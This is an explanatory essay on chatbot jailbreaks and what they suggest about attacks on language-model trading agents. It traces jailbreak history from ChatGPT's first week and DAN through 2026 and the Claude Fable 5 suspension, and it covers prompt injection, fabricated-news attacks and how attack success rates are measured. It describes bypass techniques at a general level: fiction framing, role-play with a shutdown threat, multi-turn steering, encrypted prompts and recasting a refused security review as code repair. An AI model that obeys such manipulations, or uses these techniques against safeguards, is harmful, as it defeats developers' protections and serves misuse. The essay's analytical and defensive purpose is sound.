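# Chatbot Jailbreaks and What They Imply for Manipulating Trading Systems

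## What chatbot jailbreaks are and how the restrictions work

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language, and a jailbreak is an input that gets it to do something its developer tried to prevent. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users were getting past its restrictions within days. On 4 December the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, described a game in which the player asks ChatGPT for ideas for crimes and, when it refuses, tries to persuade it to answer. He found this "pretty easy" and noted that people already called it jailbreaking. Users have since jailbroken most major chatbots, and a few prompts became famous, such as DAN, which told ChatGPT to play a character without rules.

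Programs that buy and sell securities also take in outside information, and some now run on the same kind of model as ChatGPT. Anyone who profits from a wrong trade has a reason to feed them misleading inputs. A jailbreak is a failure of restrictions, but a trading program can make a ruinous decision without any restriction failing. Because chatbots and trading systems may not share the same weakness, the speed with which people got past chatbot restrictions may not show how trading systems will fare against crafted inputs. This section first explains what a chatbot's restrictions consist of.

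### How a chatbot comes to have restrictions

Developers start by training a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The resulting language model has no restrictions at this stage, and will continue a threatening letter as readily as a recipe. The program contains only probabilities over possible next words, with no line where a developer could forbid lists of crimes, which Willison saw as the reason a flat prohibition is so hard to install.

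Safety training comes next and teaches the model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI (2022) described the first version in its launch post for ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, on those rankings and adjusted the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scored highly. In this scheme, a refusal is an answer that tends to score well after certain kinds of request. OpenAI warned in the same post that slightly rephrasing a request, or repeating it word for word, could change the answer, and that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions.

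OpenAI's researchers later changed what they reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training had taught models to judge the apparent intent of a request and then either comply in full or refuse. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for the same technical information. It answered the neutrally worded one in detail and refused the one whose wording hinted at harm. For GPT-5 they scored the answer instead. Each answer receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

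*r = h × s*

A detailed answer that plainly breaks the policy has *s* = 0 and scores 0, however useful it is. A refusal that offers sensible alternatives might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, and score 0.6. A borderline answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5 would score 0.45. Training pushes the model towards higher-scoring answers, but only on the requests that occur in training. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of its rulebook for model behaviour, that "no training process can cover everything", and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

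When a program tries to open a protected file, the operating system looks up the user's identity in a table and grants or denies access, regardless of how the request is phrased. A safety-trained model has no such table and relies almost entirely on the wording of the conversation. Training can make refusals much more reliable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests, a failure rate that would be unacceptable for a file permission.

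The third layer belongs to the operator, the company that builds a product on the model. It writes a system prompt, a text that the model receives ahead of the user's first message and that sets the task and its limits (answer questions about our products, say, and never give legal advice). Developers want this text to outrank whatever the user types. OpenAI's rulebook has a "chain of command" for such conflicts, running from the company's own rules through the developer's instructions to the user's. Some rules are hard limits and others are defaults that a user may change. For agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser or an inbox, *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the usual ordering as

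system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

where "history" means earlier conversation and "tool" means whatever a tool returns. On paper this looks like a table of permissions. In practice the model receives everything as one sequence of text, with labels for the source of each part, and it is training again that teaches it to give some labels more weight. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how that fails: inside the model, the user's request can receive too much weight and dominate the system prompt that should have overruled it.

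A safety classifier is a separate model, usually smaller than the main one, that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the classifiers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, developed. In the older design, one classifier read the request and another read the answer. Attackers exploited this separation with requests and answers that looked harmless when read apart. In the newer design, a classifier reads the answer together with the request while the main model is still producing the answer. To save money, a cheap classifier screens all the traffic and passes the suspicious part, about a tenth in one version, to a more accurate and more expensive one.

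A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues treat the blocking of harmless requests as a main design constraint. An earlier system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and theirs flagged 0.05%. For Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, Anthropic chose to block more harmless requests in order to stop more attacks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a wide "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block although they are probably benign. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), blocked requests go to a weaker model, which at launch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

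The margin also lets Anthropic grade jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets a normally blocked request past the classifiers, but the request lies inside the margin and does little harm. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour and little else, and when that behaviour is harmful, Anthropic usually rates the severity low to moderate. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. News reports that somebody has "jailbroken" a model seldom specify which kind they mean, though the kinds differ greatly. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

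The last layer is monitoring accounts over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read the flagged ones in context, and the company bans users who have broken its policies, though they can appeal. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that spread over many requests. For Astra, OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk. Monitoring often comes too late to stop the first bad answer, but it gives an attacker less time to try again. Because it relies on judgement about patterns of behaviour, it too misses some attackers and flags some legitimate users.

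### Three attacks on one assistant

A broker might offer its customers an assistant that reads the news every morning about the companies they have invested in and can place trades on their behalf. In this example, the assistant's developer has trained it to refuse any help with market manipulation.

A customer has bet against a company's shares and wants to spread a false rumour about it. She asks the assistant to write the rumour, it refuses, and she reworks the request until it complies. This is a jailbreak, in which the user writes input to get around the developer's rules.

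In a prompt injection, a third party writes input that targets the instructions a model follows. For example, a stranger publishes a web page about a company whose shares another customer owns, and hides in it a sentence telling any AI system that reads the page to sell the shares. The customer has done nothing unusual, but his assistant fetches the page, takes the sentence for an instruction, and sells.

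In the fabricated-news attack, the stranger targets the model's evidence and needs no hidden sentence. He posts a false report that the company's chief executive is under arrest. The assistant reads it, infers that the price will fall, and sells, as its owner would want if the report were true.

Willison separated jailbreaks from prompt injection in that first week, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra still reports on the two separately. But they share a mechanism. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a user's instruction overriding the system's, and a prompt injection as a tool's response overriding the user's. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) likewise analyses both as failures of priority among instructions, so a model that always obeyed the right source would resist both.

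It would still sell on the false report. Under the 2024 version of OpenAI's rulebook, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models were to treat any instructions inside quoted text or tool outputs as information. A model that follows this rule perfectly will also treat the arrest story as information, and act on it. Wang and Saxena (2026) base their study of trading agents, *Fake News, Real Crashes*, on this point. They call the attack "information injection" and place it on the "data plane", the material a system is meant to act on, as opposed to the "control plane" of prompts, roles and tool settings. Account monitoring also helps little, because the stranger has no account with the broker.

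Instructions and evidence are not always distinct. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* points out that no message is inherently one or the other, since the same email can be information in one context and a command in another. A fake article in which "analysts urge all holders to sell" works partly as evidence and partly as an instruction.

### What trading systems read

A trading algorithm is a program that places orders using rules or a learned model. The simplest kind follows rules that a person wrote, such as buying when the average price of the last 20 days rises above the average of the last 50. Such a program reads prices, volumes, and often the order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell waiting on an exchange. Someone who wants to mislead it has to change those numbers. One way is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or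 demand.

A learned price predictor replaces the written rule with a model fitted to past data. It mostly uses the same numbers, though some systems add text converted to scores. Wang and Saxena cite earlier work by Rizvani and colleagues on a system that combined a neural network's price forecast with a language model's sentiment scores for the day's headlines. A false headline can affect that system only by changing a score, not by giving it instructions.

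A trading agent is a trading algorithm that uses a language model to read text and decide trades. Brokers including Robinhood now let customers connect such agents to their accounts. The agent that Wang and Saxena built for their tests receives a snapshot of the market (the current price and a set of technical indicators), the customer's position, the money available, and a passage of news. It returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and two prices at which to close the position. The agent tested in *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also has a memory and retrieves its news from a larger store. Of the three kinds of system, only the trading agent is exposed to all three attacks. However, ordinary code between the agent and the exchange can cap the size of an order. This gives a protection that a chatbot's refusals do not, because no wording in a news story can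 change the cap.

### Attack success rate

Researchers summarize tests of all these systems with the attack success rate. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) defines it for jailbreaks as the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The rate therefore depends on what each study counts as an attempt and as a success.

Suppose the broker's assistant would otherwise hold all ten of a customer's stocks. A tester plants a false story about each company, meant to make the assistant sell. It sells four stocks, buys more of two, and holds the other four. The attack's success rate is 60% if any changed decision counts, but 40% if only sales count. A tester who writes five versions of every story, and counts a stock as soon as one version works, might report 90% for the same assistant.

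Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in well-known jailbreak research. One study had reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it kept the best of 392 answers to each request for its own method and took only one for the rival. If a request has a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, also introduces errors. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both give way half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The reported rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge mistakes more failures for successes in one system than in the other. In *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, a judge that matched answers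 against fixed rules inflated the success rate by counting irrelevant replies as successes, so the researchers replaced it with a language model.

Research on trading agents has the same problem. Wang and Saxena count any change in the action or the number of shares as a success because, they argue, an attacker can profit from any flip. In one of their tests, 474 of 543 successful flips went in the intended direction, so counting only those would have removed about an eighth of the successes. Liu and colleagues use almost the same formula, the share of decisions that differ between a clean run and a run with false news. They report 26.67% on Bitcoin data, while Wang and Saxena report an average of 62% on 15 American stocks.

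The two studies attacked their agents in different ways, so their results don't show that the second agent is more than twice as easy to fool. Wang and Saxena placed the false item directly in the text that their agent read, in most runs under a label that marked it as adversarial. Liu and colleagues mixed false items into a store of real news, from which the agent might not retrieve them, and discarded any that strayed too far from the original story or looked too easy to detect. But their attacker learned from the agent's earlier decisions and could alter its system prompt. Some of these differences make the attack harder and others easier, and neither study measured how much each one matters.

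## Public jailbreaks from ChatGPT's first week to 2026

In ChatGPT's first week, users posted screenshots of what they had got it to write, but nobody measured attack success rates. Much of the public record since then also consists of individual reports that someone jailbroke a particular model on a particular date. These reports are good evidence of how soon people got past the restrictions, but they don't reliably show how often attempts succeeded.

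### The first week

By one account from that week, users broke ChatGPT's restrictions less than a day after its release on 30 November 2022. Willison's crime game followed on 4 December. He found that opening with a blunt request made the game much harder, because the resulting refusal became part of the conversation and influenced ChatGPT's later replies. He advised moving the request into fiction, for instance by asking what the villains of a novel might do. Once ChatGPT started to play along, the earlier conversation helped the player. He asked for worse and worse ideas, and it eventually suggested cannibalism.

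OpenAI's training clearly had some effect, since users had to work around ChatGPT's refusals. By contrast, when Willison was writing his post with GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes text for programmers, it suggested crimes as soon as he typed a sentence introducing a list of them. But he suspected that nobody could fix the workarounds in ChatGPT.

Other users asked for the forbidden material as a poem, code or a dialogue, or told ChatGPT that it had entered a mode without filters. By 5 December, ChatGPT replied to the simplest version of the no-filter prompt that it had only a default mode, but a longer version still worked.

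One user retested seven of the methods then in circulation, mostly with a question about starting a car without its key. Five worked at least some of the time, and he could not reproduce a sixth. The seventh was to state something false so that ChatGPT would reveal the answer by correcting it. This had seemed to work for others, but a direct question containing the right technical term got the same information. People who post jailbreaks seldom try a direct question as well, and without that comparison, a screenshot of a forbidden answer does not prove that the trick produced it.

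### DAN

The first jailbreak to become famous was the DAN role-play, named for "do anything now". Sources disagree about who posted it first. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name, Walker, and posted on Reddit as walkerspider. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) also calls him DAN's originator. *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, instead credits a Reddit user called Seabout with the first guide to making a DAN, and dates it to 15 December 2022. The prompt it reproduces opens with the same sentences that the Post attributes to Walker, so the two did not invent DAN independently. Seabout may have been explaining a prompt that Walker had already posted, but the two news reports date Walker's post only to December. If 15 December is about right, DAN appeared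 roughly two weeks after ChatGPT.

Walker told The Washington Post that he wanted to see whether users could get around the restrictions and "show they aren't necessarily that strict". He told Getahun that other people on the forum were making deliberately evil versions of ChatGPT, and that he wanted a neutral one, partly because the restrictions also blocked material they probably should not have. He developed the prompt in about an hour and a half of testing. As DAN, ChatGPT said that the CIA killed President Kennedy and predicted that AI would escape human control on 21 December 2045, at 11:11 a.m. It also put Hitler's crimes "in context" and described the most painful order in which to pull out a person's teeth. OpenAI had tried to prevent answers like these, so DAN was a jailbreak, but much of what it produced was opinion or invention.

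Within days some users found that the prompt no longer worked. ChatGPT refused certain questions even when playing DAN, including questions about covid-19. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the gaps they had found. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the Post in December that the company was updating the model every week. Sean McGregor, the founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that users' attempts were helping OpenAI build its guardrails.

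OpenAI probably did respond to DAN, but a single refusal was weak evidence of this because ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next. In the early December retests, a method that usually worked failed once in six tries. A user who got one refusal could not tell whether OpenAI had blocked the method or the attempt had failed by chance. It was stronger evidence when many users on a forum all got refusals in the same week.

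They responded by rewriting the prompt. According to Know Your Meme, DAN 2.0 appeared on 16 December, one day after Seabout's guide, and DAN 3.0 on 9 January 2023. Between the two, the user who wrote version 2.5 noticed that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", made ChatGPT drop the character. Walker said that by February, asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough.

DAN 5.0, which a user called SessionGloomy posted on 4 February, added a threat. ChatGPT would start with 35 tokens, lose four for every refusal, and "die" at zero. Users cannot switch ChatGPT off, but SessionGloomy and many others reported that the threat worked. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Post that this resulted from next-word prediction. Giving in is a plausible next step in a conversation after a death threat.

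Vice compared the contest with OpenAI to an arms race. DAN 6.0 and a shorter prompt called SAM, for "Simple DAN", followed on 7 February, and OpenAI appeared to have added filters by then. When Vice's reporters tried the role-play, ChatGPT agreed to be DAN but then refused, as DAN, to say the worst word it knew or reveal a government secret. A user could have made such a conversation look like a successful jailbreak by posting only the first half.

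The version numbers may also exaggerate the speed of the race. DAN 6.0 came only three days after DAN 5.0, and a new number did not necessarily mean that OpenAI had blocked the old prompt. SessionGloomy told Getahun that the work was "a fun task", done partly to see how popular the post would be compared with other DAN makers' posts.

### Other products and other weaknesses

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced that it would build the technology behind ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing. Within about a week, Kevin Liu, the 21-year-old founder of a start-up, had posted a conversation in which Bing's chatbot disclosed its internal code name, Sydney, and its whole list of instructions. One instruction told it to decline any request for its rules, which were "confidential and permanent". The Washington Post, like many people at the time, called this a prompt injection, but it was a jailbreak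 in the sense used here because Liu was the user and typed the request himself. It exposed a weakness in the system prompt, since the model has to read its instructions to follow them and can repeat anything it reads.

A chatbot can invent instructions, so a leak like this needs checking. One way is to ask for the instructions in several ways and compare the answers. Users did this with ChatGPT in December 2022 and got the same text each time, character for character, which is unlikely if the model was making it up. Liu concluded that many AI safeguards "feel a little tacked-on" to systems that keep their hazardous capabilities.

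In April 2023, users appealed to sympathy by asking chatbots to play a late grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about her work at a factory. The chatbots' stories included instructions for making an incendiary weapon. The grandmother prompt didn't mention rules, whereas users of the DAN prompt had told the model it was free of them. It made a dangerous request look like a plea for comfort, which a model is likely to continue with a kind answer.

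In the best-known retail case, in December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told the dealer's chatbot to agree with anything a customer said. It then agreed to sell him a new sport utility vehicle for one dollar and called the offer legally binding. A filter for dangerous content would not have blocked his requests, because they were not dangerous. The chatbot failed because it followed the customer's instructions over the dealer's. However, it could only produce text and had no means of selling a car.

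### The releases of 2025

By 2025 some jailbreaks worked on several companies' products. On 25 April, the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected reports of software flaws since 1988, published a notice about two of them, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). In the first, which the notice calls "Inception", the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then adapts it into another in which the model acts as though it had no restrictions. This is close to what Willison had done with his novel almost two and a half years earlier, and fiction still worked even though developers had trained several generations of models in the meantime.

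Futurism reported on a different universal technique that got past the restrictions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. It combined a fictional role, unusual spelling and text formatted like the policy files developers use to set rules for their models. The formatting exploited the lack of a hard boundary between a developer's rules and a user's message.

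Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and the security company NeuralTrust reported jailbreaking the model two days later. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and NeuralTrust reported a bypass the next day. In both cases, NeuralTrust's researchers steered a long conversation step by step towards the forbidden subject, so that no single message asked for it openly. Willison had seen the same dependence on earlier conversation. NeuralTrust sells protection for AI products, which gives it a commercial interest in announcing such results quickly but does not make them false.

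Between those two releases, on 5 August, OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. On 6 August Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous jailbreaker known for attacking new models as soon as they come out, announced that he had "liberated" it. He said the results included instructions for methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware, and that it "took some tweakin". Dataconomy (2025) contrasted this with the precautions OpenAI had described. The company had put the larger model through "worst-case fine-tuning" in biology and cybersecurity, training it further to see how dangerous somebody else could make it, and its Safety Advisory Group had concluded that the model stayed below the threshold for high risk. OpenAI had also announced a $500,000 challenge to find new weaknesses.

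Pliny's announcement does not contradict OpenAI's conclusion. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing, without a clever prompt, so OpenAI assumed that the refusals would fail and tested how much harm would follow. A jailbreak within a day shows that the refusals were weak, but a list of topics does not show whether the answers about VX were correct or useful.

### Claude Fable 5 and the rest of 2026

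The most disputed claim concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Pliny said shortly afterwards that he had bypassed its restrictions by using several AI agents together to write the prompts. He published screenshots on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said was the model's system prompt. Anthropic replied that none of this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

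Anthropic gave several reasons. Some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which the company called a long-known limitation of nearly all language models. Doing this does not turn off the classifiers that guard against the worst uses. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed those classifiers to produce genuinely dangerous content.

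Much of the dispute is about what counts as a jailbreak. For Anthropic, a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Hardly any of the DAN jailbreaks would meet that standard. In the broader sense, getting Fable 5 past its own refusals was a jailbreak of the model, and Anthropic more or less concedes that it happened. Pliny's screenshots do not show that he defeated the classifiers.

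The point about answers from another model is harder to judge. Since blocked requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, a user could mistake its answer for Fable 5's. This may have happened to Pliny, though SecurityWeek does not report which model Anthropic thought had written the answers. Anthropic, unlike outsiders, can check its logs, but it was also judging a claim against its own product in launch week. On 12 June it had to withdraw Fable 5 altogether after a government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order was based on a reported method of bypassing the model's safeguards.

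In July Pliny claimed to have a universal technique but withheld it. That may be responsible, but outsiders cannot test the technique, so the claim is weaker evidence than his screenshots of Fable 5, which Anthropic could examine.

More serious misuse came to light that month, when Mascellino (2026) reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial tool for attacking computer systems on top of jailbroken Claude models. Unlike a screenshot of one lucky answer, a product needs a bypass that works repeatedly and answers good enough for customers to use.

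OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also became publicly available in July. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks within hours that made the model assist with cyberattacks. The institute's testers are professionals, so this does not show how long the public needed.

In August, Townsend (2026) described a technique that hides forbidden instructions by encrypting them, in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*. The instructions become readable only when the system decrypts them inside a protected environment, so a filter that inspects the incoming message cannot recognise them. The technique works because the check happens before decryption, and it requires no persuasion.

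The latest report is one of the weakest. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a machine-written Greek news item dated 5 December, says that a researcher tried the Inception jailbreak on Claude a few days before Anthropic's stock market listing and found that the same prompts still worked. AInauten, another automated news service, names him as Dave Kuszmar. He had described seven methods in July, two of which worked on Claude, and Anthropic had marked his reports as "resolved". He says the company has not answered him since. If he is right, a technique that the CERT Coordination Center publicised in April 2025 still worked about a year and a half later. But the account is Kuszmar's own, and iGuRu.gr cites no independent repetition of his test.

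### Days from release to first public bypass

The table counts from each product's release to the earliest public claim with a usable date. Someone may have succeeded earlier without posting it.

| Product | Released | First dated public claim | Days | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 4 December 2022 | 4 | Willison's own test; other users reported success within a day |
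| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023 | Mid-February 2023 | About 7 or fewer | Liu's published conversation |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 2 | NeuralTrust's own test |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 1 | Pliny's announcement |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8 August 2025 | 1 | NeuralTrust's own test |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Same week | Under 7 | Pliny's screenshots, which Anthropic disputes |

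All the intervals are about a week or less, but the six products are not a random sample. They are famous, and a model that took two months to jailbreak would have produced no headline about a first-day jailbreak. The numbers are also too coarse to reveal a trend. ChatGPT's interval was four days and GPT-5's was one, but GPT-5 was not necessarily easier to jailbreak, because by 2025 companies and well-known individuals were waiting for each release with methods already prepared.

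### What a case report can establish

A single success that other people can repeat proves that a bypass exists, and a dated post shows that somebody had found it by that day. One such case is also enough to disprove a developer's promise that a model will never do something.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from public jailbreak posts, because people who spend an evening on a chatbot and get only refusals rarely write about it. The number of people trying also affects how soon the first jailbreak appears. Suppose one attempt in a thousand succeeds against a model. If people make 5,000 independent attempts on the first day, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. If they make 50, it is about 5%. A popular chatbot will therefore probably be jailbroken publicly sooner than an obscure one that is equally weak.

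Secrecy also keeps some jailbreaks out of the public record. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, describe the companies' policies in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only if they sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, if they have such programmes at all.

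Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear steps for making a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply. A researcher in his position can keep quiet or publish on X, as many do, but publishing such a jailbreak would be dangerous. The public record therefore probably underrepresents the most dangerous findings relative to harmless stunts. Criminals also have reason to keep their methods secret, because developers can block the ones they learn about.

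The public record of cyberattack jailbreaks may improve, because Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting them in Fable 5. The programme pays nothing, but it requires no confidentiality agreement and allows researchers to publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same openness for jailbreaks that pose other dangers. Both have a stake in the matter because they find and report jailbreaks, but the contract terms they quote are the companies' own.

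Even a complete list of jailbreaks would be hard to total, because the entries would differ so much in severity. DAN's date for the end of human control would count as one entry, and so would the hacking tool that Trim built on Claude. Developers grade the severity of what outsiders report to them, but they often keep their criteria private, and one company may put a finding in its top category that another considers minor. The grade also depends on whether the forbidden answer is correct, which a screenshot cannot show. A fluent recipe for a nerve agent may contain an error that only a chemist would notice, and most people who post jailbreaks cannot check.

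## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

The lack of an agreed measure of severity had its largest consequences in June 2026, when a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor led the US government to impose export controls on Claude Fable 5. Nobody could use the model for nearly three weeks. The case is the best-documented public jailbreak, although much of what journalists know about the government's side comes from unnamed officials.

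### From release to shutdown and back

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted members of Project Glasswing. In that programme, selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its safeguards.

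Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week, and its researchers found a way to make the model do security work it normally refused. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos, largely because AI-powered attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day and added that other companies' models worried him too. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

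Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access as an export, even inside the United States, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m.

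Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier and promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, as well as quick notice of significant jailbreaks.

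### What the bypass yielded

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. Kahn (2026) summarises her findings in *‘Fix this code’*. The researchers gave Fable 5 software with known vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security issues but repaired it when they asked for that instead. They then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

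The technique exploited the overlap between repairing code and finding its flaws. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, so a model that repairs code also reveals where the code is weak. OpenAI's o3 was similarly vulnerable to neutrally worded requests.

On the day of the order, Anthropic described the results as a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Its account of 30 June added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the ability to write such demonstrations appeared to be what had alarmed the White House. A demonstration can give attackers a blueprint for breaking in, but it also helps defenders understand what to protect. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration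 into a fully automated attack.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tried eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models.

The comparison is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran it on its own behalf, and it covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it could not show whether similar requests would have led Fable 5 to harder flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Stamos similarly said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux operating system and ask for every security bug, and he added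 that Amazon had not claimed otherwise.

### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, published the government's case on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his argument that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that the public version was acceptable only while its guardrails worked. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past them. According to him, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the guardrails or withdraw the model, and the government acted "reluctantly" after he declined. Sacks thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was hard to describe as anything but serious.

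This explains why officials took no action against GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws. One official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The argument has some force, because three days after a release nobody knows how much further others can take a bypass, and the possible damage depends on the model behind the safeguards. A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

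The government may have had reasons besides the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had widened access to Mythos. Tom's Hardware reports that a source told Semafor the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon after a dispute over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied any connection.

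Anthropic argued in its statement of 12 June that the government was applying a standard no developer could meet. The company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and outside firms had spent thousands of hours red teaming Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote that applying a rule under which one such jailbreak justified a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

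Sacks judged the bypass by what the model could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic judged it by what the researchers had got out of the model. Anthropic has the better evidence about that output, but on 12 June it could not rule out a worse bypass later.

Stamos organised an open letter against the order, addressed to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media gives its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" and dates it to Sunday 14 June. About 100 security professionals had signed it by the next day, including some from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom. They argued that the reported technique allowed only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability, and that several other models could do the same. They said removing Fable 5 would do little to stop attackers and would take a tool away from defenders just as Chinese models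 were improving.

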